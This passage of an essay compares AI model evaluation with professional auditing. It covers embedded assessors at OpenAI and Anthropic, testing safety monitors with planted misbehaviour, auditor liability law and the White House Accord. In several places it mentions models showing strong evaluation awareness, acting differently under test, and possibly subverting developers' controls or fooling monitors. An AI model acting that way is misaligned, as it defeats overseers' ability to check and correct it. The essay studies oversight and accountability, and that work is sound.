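Apollo Research has agreed terms with OpenAI that come closer to the profession's approach. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) announced in November that six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo may publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. An accountant, by contrast, would not need a formal statement from the company before letting an employee's remark affect her opinion.

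Auditors also test controls. An accountant who can't check every payment may test whether the system that blocks unauthorised payments works. A practitioner could test an AI developer's monitoring in the same way. OpenAI has preliminarily agreed to let METR assess its monitors again. Suppose the practitioner plants 59 examples of known misbehaviour in the records of an agent's work and the monitor flags all of them. By the same formula, she can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of such examples. She can reach this conclusion without knowing the limits of the model's abilities, but it would not cover a model that hid its misbehaviour in some new way.

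Auditors bring in experts for technical questions. A biologist could judge whether a set of laboratory questions covers the steps that actually hold attackers back, and a skilled hacker could try to elicit more capability from the model than the first team did. Experts can greatly improve the evidence, but none of them knows every future method of attack.

When these methods fail, auditors have standard ways to say so, and AI evaluators are developing some of their own. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce, a nonprofit research group, promises to report what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. Readers would need this information to understand a qualified conclusion. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so its public conclusion could not cover them. Evaluators sometimes do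 the equivalent of disclaiming a conclusion. Longterm Wiki reports that Apollo could not properly assess Claude Opus 4.6's alignment because it found the model's evaluation awareness "so strong".

### The comparison with accounting estimates

Auditors often give opinions on accounts that contain uncertain figures. For example, a cement company that may have to restore a quarry in 25 years must include an estimate of the cost in its accounts. The auditor tests the company's assumptions, compares them with the cost of earlier restorations, and checks that the estimate falls within a range she has calculated herself. If she can give reasonable assurance on accounts that include this estimate, she may be able to do the same for the results of a capability test.

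This is a good answer to the objection that uncertainty or judgement rules out an opinion. It also partly answers the worry about evaluation awareness. Managers try to look their best for auditors, who respond with surprise visits and evidence from third parties. Evaluators can similarly make their tests hard to distinguish from real use.

The comparison is weaker for claims that a model lacks an ability. The quarry's auditor can look at what earlier restorations cost, whereas Barnett and Thiergart point out that forecasts of AI capabilities lack an established track record. The auditor's range is also likely to be much narrower. The top of METR's standard interval for GPT-5.6 Sol was eight times the bottom, and an auditor with such a wide range for a large cost would have serious doubts about giving a clean opinion. More importantly, the auditor is estimating a likely cost, so small errors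 matter little. A practitioner who says that a model can't do something is ruling out a worst case, and a single overlooked method could prove the claim wrong.

### What a practitioner could sign now

An honest practitioner could give quite different conclusions about the same model, depending on which claim she is assessing. The table covers the case where she has suitable criteria and good access.

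| Claim | What she could probably give |
|---|---|
| The model solved 14 of 100 named tasks under a published protocol | Reasonable assurance |
| The model can exploit a particular flaw in a particular program | Reasonable assurance, once she has seen it do so |
| A named team of experts spent three months trying to get the model to attack a test network, and failed | Reasonable assurance about what the team did and found |
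| No amateur could use the model to attack such a network | Limited assurance at best |
| The model cannot help anyone attack such a network | No assurance, only findings |

The fourth claim is the difficult one. Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators can probably do better than amateurs. A practitioner could define an amateur by skill, budget and time, check that the evaluators had clearly better resources, and report that nothing had come to her attention to suggest that the claim was wrong. But in 2024 Barnett and Thiergart also thought it extremely likely that evaluations were overlooking important threats or failing to draw out models' full abilities. If the practitioner thought the same of the tests she was examining, she would not have enough evidence for limited assurance either.

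A wrong conclusion about biological weapons could be catastrophic, so limited assurance might not be meaningful in this area. No current test could support reasonable assurance that a model would not help an amateur make such a weapon. The practitioner should therefore report what the evaluators did and found, and leave governments and the developer to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

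### How long a conclusion lasts

A finding that a model solved 14 of 100 tasks on 1 March remains true, but a conclusion about what the model can't do may become wrong even if nobody changes the model. Researchers found a better scaffold for GPT-4 Turbo without changing the model itself, and a reassuring conclusion based on its earlier 5% score would no longer have held.

A practitioner also can't assume that repeating last year's test exactly will provide equally good evidence. According to Infobae, OpenAI writes that evaluation awareness has increased with each generation of its models, and that a test environment that seemed realistic to one generation may look artificial to the next. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests with monitoring and adversarial auditing, in which other AI agents search for failures. This should help, since a method that keeps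 changing is harder for a model to recognise.

METR has tried limiting a conclusion to a set period. In its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it projected how far OpenAI's models might improve over the next six months if the existing trend continued. Its pessimistic estimate was a time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR considered anything below 20 hours too low to pose either of the two dangers it was assessing, which were AI systems speeding up AI research more than tenfold and AI agents surviving independently of humans. It therefore judged the risk of an AI takeover from OpenAI's models in that period to be very low, barring a sudden breakthrough.

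In June 2026 METR used its standard method to estimate 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is consistent with the projection, though METR was by then using a newer version of its task suite. But the upper end of the interval was 40 hours, twice the level that METR had treated as reassuring. The projection may have been right, but METR could no longer measure precisely enough to be sure.

A practitioner could give her conclusion an end date, as METR does. She could also list events that would end it sooner, such as a new version of the model, access to a powerful new tool, or a published technique that greatly raises the model's scores. The EU's yearly cycle for online platforms would be too slow for conclusions about a developer's newest models. METR has described trends in which the time horizon doubles every four to seven months, which would make it three to eight times as long after a year.

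## Who is liable when the conclusion is wrong

A conclusion about a model's capabilities can easily be wrong, because an attacker may find a method that the evaluators missed. An auditor who signs an opinion may have to pay for a careless mistake, which is one reason to trust her signature. But courts have mostly made auditors pay only their clients and a few other people they knew would use the report, which is probably less protection than the public expects.

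### What auditors owe their clients and everyone else

In February 1924 the accountants Touche, Niven & Co. certified the balance sheet of Fred Stern & Co., a rubber importer. The balance sheet showed a net worth of about $1.07 million, but the company was insolvent. One of its employees had added $706,843 of fictitious sales to the ledger by hand, and a junior accountant on the audit included them in his total. The only support for the sales was 17 invoices with no shipping numbers or customers' order numbers, and the auditors could not recall whether they had looked at the invoices.

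A finance company lent Stern money relying on the certificate, lost it when Stern went bankrupt, and sued the auditors. A jury awarded the company $187,576 for negligence. In *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche* (1931), the New York Court of Appeals agreed that a jury could find the audit careless but rejected the award. The auditors had supplied 32 copies of the certificate without knowing who would see them. Their contract obliged them to take care on Stern's behalf, but they owed no such duty to a lender nobody had mentioned to them. Chief Judge Cardozo feared that if they did, a single slip could create "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class".

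Fraud was different, because the auditors owed honesty to everyone who might see the certificate. The court held that claiming knowledge one doesn't have can be fraud, even if one believes the claim. The auditors had certified as a fact that the balance sheet matched the books, so the court ordered a new trial on fraud. They argued that they had checked about 200 invoices chosen at random, but they did not claim that any of the 17 was among them. The court thought sampling was probably enough for ordinary entries but did not excuse ignoring a suspicious one.

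English law is similarly strict. In *Caparo Industries Plc v Dickman* (1990), Caparo claimed that it had relied on carelessly audited accounts when it bought shares to take over another company. The House of Lords held that someone who makes a careless statement is liable for another person's financial loss only if she gave the statement to a known recipient for a specific purpose she knew of, and the recipient relied on it. The purpose of a company's yearly audit was to help shareholders exercise their rights at the general meeting, not to help anyone decide whether to buy shares. Caparo therefore lost, even though it was already a shareholder when it made some of its purchases.

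Many American courts follow a wider rule, section 552 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American law. The California Supreme Court adopted it in *Bily v. Arthur Young & Co* (1992), after investors lost money in Osborne Computer. Arthur Young had approved accounts showing a profit of $69,000, but the investors' expert put the true figure at a loss of more than $3 million.

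Under section 552, an auditor who carelessly gives false information is liable to the limited group of people she means to guide, or knows her client means to guide, in a particular kind of transaction. She doesn't need to know their names. If her client says it needs the audit to borrow $50,000, she can be liable to whichever bank lends the money. But if the client agrees to show the report to one bank only and then shows it to others, she isn't liable to the others.

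A few states went further and protected readers whose reliance the auditor could have foreseen. Suppose the cement company's practitioner carelessly approves a wrong emissions figure. The table shows how three rules that the California Supreme Court described in 1992 would apply to her.

| Who relied on her report | New York | Restatement | New Jersey |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lender she had met, which she knew would use the report to decide on a loan | Liable | Liable | Liable |
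| An unnamed lender, for a loan she knew the company was seeking | Probably not liable | Liable | Liable |
| A lender that got the report from the company, when nobody had told her about a loan | Not liable | Not liable | Liable |
| An investor who got the report from a friend | Not liable | Not liable | Not liable |

The practitioner's choice of intended users therefore matters in law as well as under ISAE 3000. A report addressed to a specific lender for a specific loan exposes her to much more legal risk than one addressed to nobody in particular.

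### Investors' rights under section 11

American law gives investors stronger rights when a company offers shares to the public. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 (*Civil liabilities on account of false registration statement*) lets them sue over a material falsehood in the registration statement, the document a company files before the offering. They can sue accountants, engineers, appraisers and "any person whose profession gives authority to a statement made by him", but only over the parts that the expert agreed to be named as having prepared or certified.

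Investors usually don't have to prove that they relied on the statement. The person suing usually has to prove carelessness, but here the expert has to prove that she investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe that what she wrote was true.

The law also limits how much the expert can owe. Suppose a company sells its shares at $40, an investor later buys one for $50, and it is worth $25 when he sues. He can recover at most $15, because his loss is calculated from the $40 offering price. If the expert proves that $5 of the fall had nothing to do with her mistake, he gets $10.

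An AI evaluator could face such a claim if it consented to a developer quoting its report in an offering. Whether AI evaluation is a profession that "gives authority" to a statement is debatable, but the case that it is would be stronger if evaluators adopted professional standards. An evaluator could avoid liability by refusing to be named, but not by making investors waive their rights, because the U.S. Code makes such waivers void.

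### Regulators and the Wirecard case

A regulator can punish a careless auditor even if nobody can sue her. The UK regulator, for example, fined BDO for faking audit evidence. American accounting firms must also let outsiders review their work. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for frontier AI, which could set standards, withdraw accreditation and impose fines. It might check an audit's quality by giving a second auditor the same access and asking it to repeat the work. AI evaluators currently need no accreditation, so nobody can punish a careless one by withdrawing it.

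The collapse of Wirecard, a German payments company, shows how hard it can be to make an auditor pay. EY approved Wirecard's accounts for years before refusing to sign the 2019 accounts in the summer of 2020. According to dpa-AFX's *Urteil in Sicht*, prosecutors estimate the damage at about three billion euros. Markus Braun, Wirecard's former chief executive, denies all the charges against him. dpa-AFX's *Wirecard-Skandal* describes EY as the investors' real target, because EY is solvent and the investors have little hope of recovering anything from Braun and his colleagues.

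In October 2026 Germany's Federal Court of Justice confirmed that Wirecard's investors could not include its auditor, EY, in a model case, a procedure that settles questions common to many claims. The procedure covered false information given to the capital markets, and the lower court had reasoned that Wirecard's managers, not EY, had published the accounts. Investors can still sue EY separately. Schirp Schmidt-Morsbach's *Anlegerklagen in Sachen Wirecard* (2026) reports that, according to the court, EY would be liable only for intentional harm contrary to public policy. The law firm represents the lead investor and considers the evidence against EY overwhelming, but it expects the cases to continue into 2027, when investors would have waited about seven years with no guarantee of being paid.

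### What an AI evaluator risks

It isn't clear whether any court has ruled on an AI evaluator's failure to detect a dangerous capability, so the cases on accountants' liability are the best available guide. Suppose an evaluator reports finding no evidence that a model could break into hospital networks. The developer releases the model, and a criminal uses it to shut down 50 hospitals.

| Who might sue the evaluator | Best argument | Main difficulty |
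|---|---|---|
| The developer | The evaluator broke its contract by testing carelessly | The contract may limit what the evaluator owes, and the developer may have restricted its access |
| A hospital group that bought the model, if the evaluator knew the report was for that decision | Section 552 | The group must show that it reasonably relied on the report and lost money as a result |
| A company that found the report online | Fraud, if the evaluator claimed to know something it hadn't checked | Carelessness is generally not enough |
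| Investors in the developer | Section 11, if the evaluator agreed to be named in the offering documents | The evaluator can defend itself by proving that it investigated reasonably |
| A patient injured because of the attack | The evaluator's carelessness contributed to a physical injury | The patient never relied on the report, and a criminal caused the harm |

The injured patient's claim is the hardest to predict. The limits in *Ultramares* and *Caparo* apply to financial losses. Even in 1931, the New York Court of Appeals accepted that a manufacturer could be liable to a stranger injured by its product, but it distinguished releasing a physical danger from circulating words. A report that helps put a dangerous model on the market partly resembles both. The evaluator could also point to the criminal's part in the harm. In a Mississippi case described by the California Supreme Court, an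 auditor escaped liability because the loss resulted from crimes committed after the audit.

METR's published reports would probably protect it well against claims from most readers. It writes for the public, governments and companies in general, much as a yearly audit is done for no particular transaction. It also warned readers not to treat its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol as robust oversight or accountability, so a reader would struggle to argue that she had reasonably relied on it as either. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR stated that it had not verified OpenAI's assurances, whereas the accountants in *Ultramares* got into trouble for certifying something they hadn't checked.

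These warnings are honest, and a careful practitioner would also disclose the limits of her evidence. But a practitioner still gives a conclusion and takes responsibility for it within those limits. If an evaluator disclaims accountability for the whole exercise, readers can judge its work only by the evidence and the evaluator's reputation.

Published reports don't establish how much an evaluator could owe the developer. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers usually give access to non-public information under individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. So outsiders often can't tell whether the evaluator has capped its liability, or whether the developer has agreed to pay if a third party sues.

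### Safe harbours and liability shields

Brundage and colleagues want a safe harbour for auditors, meaning a rule that protects them from legal claims if they meet certain conditions. They worry that an auditor might turn down the riskiest systems because it could owe far more than its fee or its share of the blame would justify. For example, a developer might sue over an honest but unfavourable audit that made its share price fall. Auditors usually have much less money than the developers they examine.

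Their safe harbour would cover auditors who act in good faith and follow established best practices. An auditor would have to show that it had met these conditions, if necessary after a dispute had begun, so the protection would not be blanket immunity. They also want to avoid a "liability gap", in which neither the auditor nor the developer is liable for harm within the scope of the audit.

The case for protecting auditors from liability is strongest when the developer sues over an unfavourable conclusion, because the threat of such a lawsuit could discourage auditors from reporting bad news, with no benefit to readers. The case is much weaker when an auditor carelessly approved a dangerous model, because protection would remove one of the auditor's reasons to be careful.

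Requiring best practice partly answers this objection. Even without the safe harbour, an auditor that had followed good practice would often have a reasonable defence against a negligence claim, much like an expert under section 11. The main benefit of the safe harbour would be that the auditor knew in advance what it had to do. That requires detailed rules, which capability testing mostly lacks. If an evaluator used standard tools a week after somebody published a much better method for eliciting a model's capabilities, lawyers could dispute whether the evaluator had followed best practice.

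Protection is a separate matter for outside researchers, who test a product without an agreement with the developer. The developer may close their accounts or threaten to sue them for breaking its terms of service. Brundage and colleagues want to protect them from both if they report flaws responsibly and don't misuse sensitive information. Developers could promise this now, as many software companies already do for people who find security flaws. The proposal is fairly easy to accept, because these researchers don't generally sign opinions for others to rely on.

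A liability shield for developers is much more controversial. Some proposals would protect a developer from certain lawsuits if it submitted to an audit or took other approved steps. Brundage and colleagues don't endorse these proposals, but they think the case for a shield is strongest when a user knowingly misuses a model in a way that even best practice could not plausibly have prevented. They warn that a broad shield in exchange for a shallow audit by unqualified people would make almost everyone worse off.

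The danger is greatest if the law protects both the auditor and the developer. Suppose the attack on the 50 hospitals costs $2 billion. If only the auditor has a safe harbour, the hospitals can still try to recover their losses from the developer. If passing the audit also shields the developer, they can recover only from the criminal, who is unlikely to be able to pay, so the audit would have left the hospitals worse off than if nobody had done it.

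### Whether anyone would sign

American judges have disagreed about whether wider liability improves audits. The New Jersey Supreme Court, as quoted by the California Supreme Court, expected it to make accounting firms do more thorough reviews and supervise their staff more closely. It also reasoned that the firms could insure themselves, and that much of the extra cost would fall on their clients and the clients' shareholders and customers. The Wisconsin Supreme Court added that without wider liability, lenders would have to absorb bad loans or hire their own accountants, and would charge borrowers more.

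The California Supreme Court was unconvinced and thought wider liability would more likely make audits expensive and hard to obtain. An auditor works in an environment the client controls, and when the client fails, she is often the only solvent party left to sue. The court also noted that investors and lenders are usually sophisticated enough to protect themselves by contract.

Some of these points apply even more strongly to AI evaluators, because evaluators depend on the developer for access and nobody can say exactly how much testing is reasonable. But hospital patients can't negotiate a contract with an evaluator, so the argument that users can protect themselves is much weaker.

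Evaluators might refuse to sign because their expected liability could exceed their fee. Suppose an evaluator charges $450,000, the middle of Brundage and colleagues' estimate for an AAL-1 audit, and has a one in 1,000 chance of being liable for $2 billion. Its expected liability is $2 million, more than four times its fee. A large accounting firm would probably refuse the job or demand a much higher price.

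A small evaluator might still accept it. If it has only $5 million, it can't pay more than that whatever a court decides, so its expected payment is only $5,000. It would also lose its business, which is a serious deterrent, but the hospitals would still be $1.995 billion short. Brundage and colleagues expect poorly funded auditors to avoid the riskiest systems. But unlimited liability could instead drive away well-funded firms and leave the work to evaluators that can't cover the losses.

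A cap on liability would make the risk manageable. If the law limited the evaluator's liability to $10 million, the expected cost would be $10,000, or about 2% of the fee. Section 11 already limits damages to the offering price, though that limit depends on the investors' stake rather than the auditor's fee. A contract can also cap liability, but the cap wouldn't normally bind people who hadn't agreed to it. Any cap should exclude fraud, since an auditor can avoid liability for fraud by being honest.

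A liability cap works best if the evaluator can pay up to the limit, so the law could require evaluators to carry insurance for that amount. Insurers would have trouble pricing this coverage because they have little experience with claims against AI evaluators. They could still ask useful questions before selling a policy, such as who reviews the evaluator's work and how the evaluator handles conflicts of interest.

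Brundage and colleagues' insurance proposals mostly concern the companies that build and use AI. Some insurers have begun to exclude harm caused by AI from their policies, while others sell special cover for it. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide which exclusions to allow, and to require frontier developers that sell to governments to have explicit cover for AI risks. They think insurance suits the ordinary risks of using AI better than the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models.

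Brundage would also like insurers to take audits into account when they set premiums. That would give developers a financial reason to get audited and insurers a reason to care whether the audits were good. Insurers would also benefit from more demand for developers' cover. AVERI, the institute Brundage co-founded, receives money from the AI Underwriting Company, and *Frontier AI Auditing* has two co-authors affiliated with the company.

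Neither a cap nor private insurance would cover most of a $2 billion loss. A government could promise to pay whatever remained after the evaluator, the developer and their insurers had paid their shares. This public indemnity would compensate victims even if a small evaluator could not pay for a catastrophe. But taxpayers would be paying for a risk the developer chose to take, and a developer that expected the government to cover the largest losses would have less reason to prevent them. The government could reduce this problem by charging developers for the protection and making them pay a large first share of any loss.

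## What outside auditors of frontier developers are being asked to do

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which each company is to bring in outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". The National Law Review points out that it sets no penalties and puts no agency in charge of compliance.

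The Accord describes four layers. The company sets up internal controls to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and to stop the models from hacking into other systems. An internal team makes sure the controls work. The company also works with an "independent external auditor or evaluator", who assesses whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

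### Checking a control and measuring a capability

Under the Accord, the outside auditor has to find out whether the company's precautions work, not what a model can do. Accountants know this kind of work much better than they know model testing.

Suppose a developer runs its agents in a sealed environment, and a monitor alerts an engineer whenever an agent tries to reach the internet. The developer's policy gives the engineer 15 minutes to respond. An auditor would ask whether this control is well designed, for example whether the monitor covers every environment where agents run. She would then ask whether it worked throughout the year. She could trigger a few alerts herself and compare the times of 60 past alerts with the response times. If engineers did not answer four of those alerts because they came at the weekend, the control did not always operate as intended.

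An evaluator who measures the model's hacking ability does not learn whether anyone answers the alerts. Controls can be excellent or useless whatever the model's capability, so a test of one can't replace a test of the other. Apollo Research argues that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and controls as on the model itself, which is a good reason to ask about controls.

Controls also suit an assurance engagement better than capabilities do, because they leave records of what the company did. American accountants already examine companies' data-security controls in SOC 2 engagements.

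The two jobs overlap when a capability test is itself a control, for example when a developer has promised to test every new model before its staff use it.

### What the Accord leaves open

The Accord's only criterion is that controls operate "as intended", and the developer decides what is intended. This works when the intention is precise, like the 15-minute limit. If the policy only requires staff to respond "promptly", two auditors could disagree about a delay of an hour. And if the developer intended its staff to check the alerts once a week, an auditor would have to report that the control was operating as intended, even though it was dangerously slow.

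The Accord mentions no level of assurance. It provides for assessments and reports, but not for an opinion, and the reports go to the board committee. Reporting to a board committee doesn't by itself rule out an assurance engagement, because the IAASB accepts that one part of a company can be the intended user of a report on another, such as a supervisory board that wants assurance about its executives. But the company doesn't have to publish anything, so, as The National Law Review observes, the public may have to take the company's word that it passed.

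Nor does the Accord bind the auditor to any professional rules. It doesn't define independence, list qualifications or prescribe a method of testing.

The words "auditor or evaluator" are therefore important. An accounting firm that examined 40 controls over a year and gave reasonable assurance on them would satisfy the Accord. So, apparently, would a research group that spent six weeks trying to fool the monitors and reported the results. The research group's work might well be more useful, since it could find a way around a monitor that the accountants had only seen handle ordinary cases. But if one developer hired the accountants and another hired the researchers, a bank told only that both had met the Accord wouldn't know that just the first had an opinion it might rely on. The two jobs are easy to confuse. CalMatters' *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*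 (2026) describes AI evaluators as a new class of professionals "who audit systems on behalf of the companies that create them".

So the Accord permits an assurance engagement without calling for one.

### Hiring the auditor before writing the standards

In October Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which is to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Gold's *White House's AI task force gets to work* (2026) reports that the task force formally adopted its charter that month. On 3 December its members met the signatories of the AI Responsibility Accord, and the White House announced several dates, reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

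| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim for the board committee to meet and review compliance with the Accord |

A company could hire its auditor a month before it has the standards she is supposed to apply. This order is odd because ISAE 3000 requires a practitioner to consider whether the criteria are suitable before she accepts the work. She could sign a contract in December to prepare for a later engagement, but if she helped the company write the standards in the meantime, she would then be checking controls she had partly designed.

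The description of the job has also changed. The Accord calls for an outsider to assess whether the controls work, while the December statement calls for an auditor "to monitor model safety". The company's own controls are meant to do the monitoring. An outsider who watched the models every day and raised the alarm would be one of those controls, and somebody else would have to check her work. The word "monitor" may just be loose drafting in a press statement. The statement also drops "or evaluator", but nothing else in it suggests that the White House meant to exclude evaluators.

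No signatory appears to have named an accounting firm for the role by early December. OpenAI came closest in November, when it announced four outside assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the announcement as supporting the company's commitments under the Accord.

### Two auditors and a sceptic

Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, welcomes the Accord but objects that it doesn't specify who may do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. She gives the example of a firm reviewing controls it helped to design, which is a risk if companies hire auditors before standards are in place. She also worries that customers will mistake a favourable report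 on a narrow set of controls for an endorsement of the whole system.

Desai wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of conflicts and independent checks on the assessors' work. These proposals cover the professional rules fairly well but the criteria much less. A highly qualified and independent auditor would still have to decide what "promptly" means. Desai accepts that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals are automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system. She praises a new joint product from the AICPA and the AI Underwriting Company (AIUC) that combines a SOC 2 examination with a certificate based on quarterly technical tests of AI agents.

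Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, which also audits technology companies, makes a more commercial argument in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026). He says rules for auditors would protect the public and also stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. This seems right, because if the Accord accepts three weeks of interviews as readily as six months of testing, a company that only wants to comply has good reason to buy the interviews.

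Both executives would gain from rules that favoured established firms like theirs, but they are right that the Accord contains no rules about auditors.

*Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". That is too harsh a description of capability scores, but not an absurd one, given how unstable METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol were. It is a poor description of the work in the Accord's third layer, because checking whether an engineer answered an alert doesn't require a theory of machine intelligence.

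### State laws

Illinois has gone further than the White House. Its SB 315, which legislators passed in 2026, requires annual independent audits from 2028. Mowshowitz's *AI #170* describes the bill as a variation on California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act with third-party auditing added. Those two laws require large developers to publish safety policies, so the most likely criteria for an Illinois audit are the promises in those policies. In that case, the audit would resemble the compliance reviews that Homewood and colleagues proposed.

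A legal duty to have an "audit" doesn't guarantee an opinion. New York City's Local Law 144 also requires an "audit", but the auditor only has to calculate ratios. The Illinois audits will provide assurance if auditors must sign a conclusion, state its level of assurance, and follow a named set of professional standards. Otherwise, an auditor could comply by delivering a list of findings each year.

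In its 2025 form, California's SB 813 would have let the state designate private bodies to certify AI models, and a certificate would have given the developer a defence against some injury claims. Courts and others would have relied on the private body's conclusion, so the case for holding that body to assurance standards is very strong. The 2025 text of California's AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and given people a way to report auditors' misconduct. Enrolment would let the public see who the auditors are, and a complaints system might catch some bad ones, but neither provides criteria for judging a model.

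It isn't clear whether Virginia has published its study of independent verification organisations, which was due on 1 November 2026. The study would be most useful if it settled who should write the criteria.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

The most ambitious requests come from the developers. In an essay of 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged that his company would give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators are to verify that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of finished models and of their training process. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the pledge in full. Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company would do the same.

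Only part of this is assurance work. Verifying that a company has kept its commitments could be an assurance engagement if the commitments are clear enough to serve as criteria. An evaluator who reports incidents acts more like an inspector, who tells people what has gone wrong without giving an opinion on everything else. Helping to assess alignment could range from running tests to advising the staff who train the models, and giving advice would make the evaluator less independent.

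Amodei compared the arrangement to banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors inside a bank. Gyges replies that Anthropic can take away any authority METR, which Amodei named as a possible evaluator, has over it. This is a strong objection to the comparison, since a bank can't dismiss its supervisor, but a weaker objection to calling the work an audit, because a company can usually replace its auditor. Gyges also thinks METR would probably fail an accountant's independence test, because some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies and it shares a building with some of them. An accounting firm would normally take the affected people off the job, but METR is small and might have trouble replacing them.

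On 18 September Anthropic announced that it had chosen the consulting company Accenture to evaluate its AI models, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, Accenture partner for independent frontier AI evaluation*, the embedded evaluators will be able to watch models in training, follow decisions about how Anthropic builds and deploys them, and talk directly to employees. Anthropic concedes that no standards yet exist for the evaluators' access or reports. It will pay Accenture directly for now but thinks governments or a pooled fund should eventually provide the money.

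Payment by the client is normal in assurance. The joint investment is more of a problem, because the accountants' code restricts close business relationships between a firm and a client it examines. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 researchers published a letter on what embedded evaluators need to be independent. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* lists their minimum conditions: AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator, the evaluator should not have other significant business with them, and no payment should depend on its findings. A large consulting company that helps clients adopt AI may struggle to meet the second condition.

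### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI was more specific about what it wanted. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that on 22 September the company published four areas for outside assessors to examine and seven principles for them to follow. One principle gives OpenAI time to fix problems before the findings are published. That delay is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could use, but it shouldn't change an assurance conclusion. If a monitor failed in October and OpenAI repaired it in November, a report on October should still record the failure.

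In November the company announced the assessors in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a different job.

| Assessor | What it will do | Nearest professional equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Assess four claims about whether models work against OpenAI's attempts to align and control them | Attestation, with no stated level of assurance |
| Goodfire | Study the insides of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers improve them | Consulting |
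| METR | Search OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run for misbehaviour that its tests and monitors may have missed | An investigation |
| METR, under a preliminary agreement | Test OpenAI's monitors | An examination of a control |
| Transluce | Spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests of whether its models deceive, manipulate or cheat | A technical peer review |

METR's test of the monitors fits the Accord's third layer best, because it checks whether detection works. Goodfire's work, which fits worst, looks to Mowshowitz a lot like contract work for OpenAI. He cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

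Apollo's task looks most like an assurance engagement. The four claims are that training did not encourage models to subvert OpenAI's controls, that strong evaluations and red-teaming do not draw out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. A practitioner would need definitions before signing anything, since "strong" evaluations could mean a week's work or a year's. The claim about internal use concerns past events that should have left records, but a search of those records would miss any attempt that neither the monitors nor the searchers recognised. Her conclusion on that claim would therefore depend heavily on the claim about detection.

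Apollo and Transluce have better reporting terms than METR had for GPT-5.6 Sol, when OpenAI could block some conclusions. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential material, including the evidence for a conclusion, but cannot request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Transluce has editorial control of its public report and will give the full version to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This fits the Accord's fourth layer and means that someone outside management sees the full report.

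The access is much narrower than Altman promised. Transluce says its own access is not "employee-like", and OpenAI approves the staff it sends. Screening people for security risks is reasonable, but a company that can reject an assessor's staff could also keep out its sharpest critics. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they discuss anything substantive. A worried employee might well keep quiet as a result. An assurance practitioner who accepted this term would have to find the same evidence elsewhere or say in her conclusion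 that she couldn't.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors may investigate and gives each assessor different terms. OpenAI's announcement includes protocols on conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication, which partly overlap with the accountants' code, but OpenAI itself published these rules for its own assessors.

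OpenAI responds that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. Governments are only starting to help. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop that the EU's AI Office held on how qualified and independent evaluators should be. But standards for independence, evidence and signed conclusions have existed for years, and OpenAI could ask its next assessors to follow them. There is still no agreement on how much of a developer's code or internal messaging an embedded evaluator should see.

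## Which name fits each kind of work

The White House Accord lets a company hire an "auditor or evaluator", as if the two words were interchangeable. The choice may not affect the work itself, since METR could run the same tests under either title. But many people who hear about the work will never read the report, so the name may be most of what they know about it.

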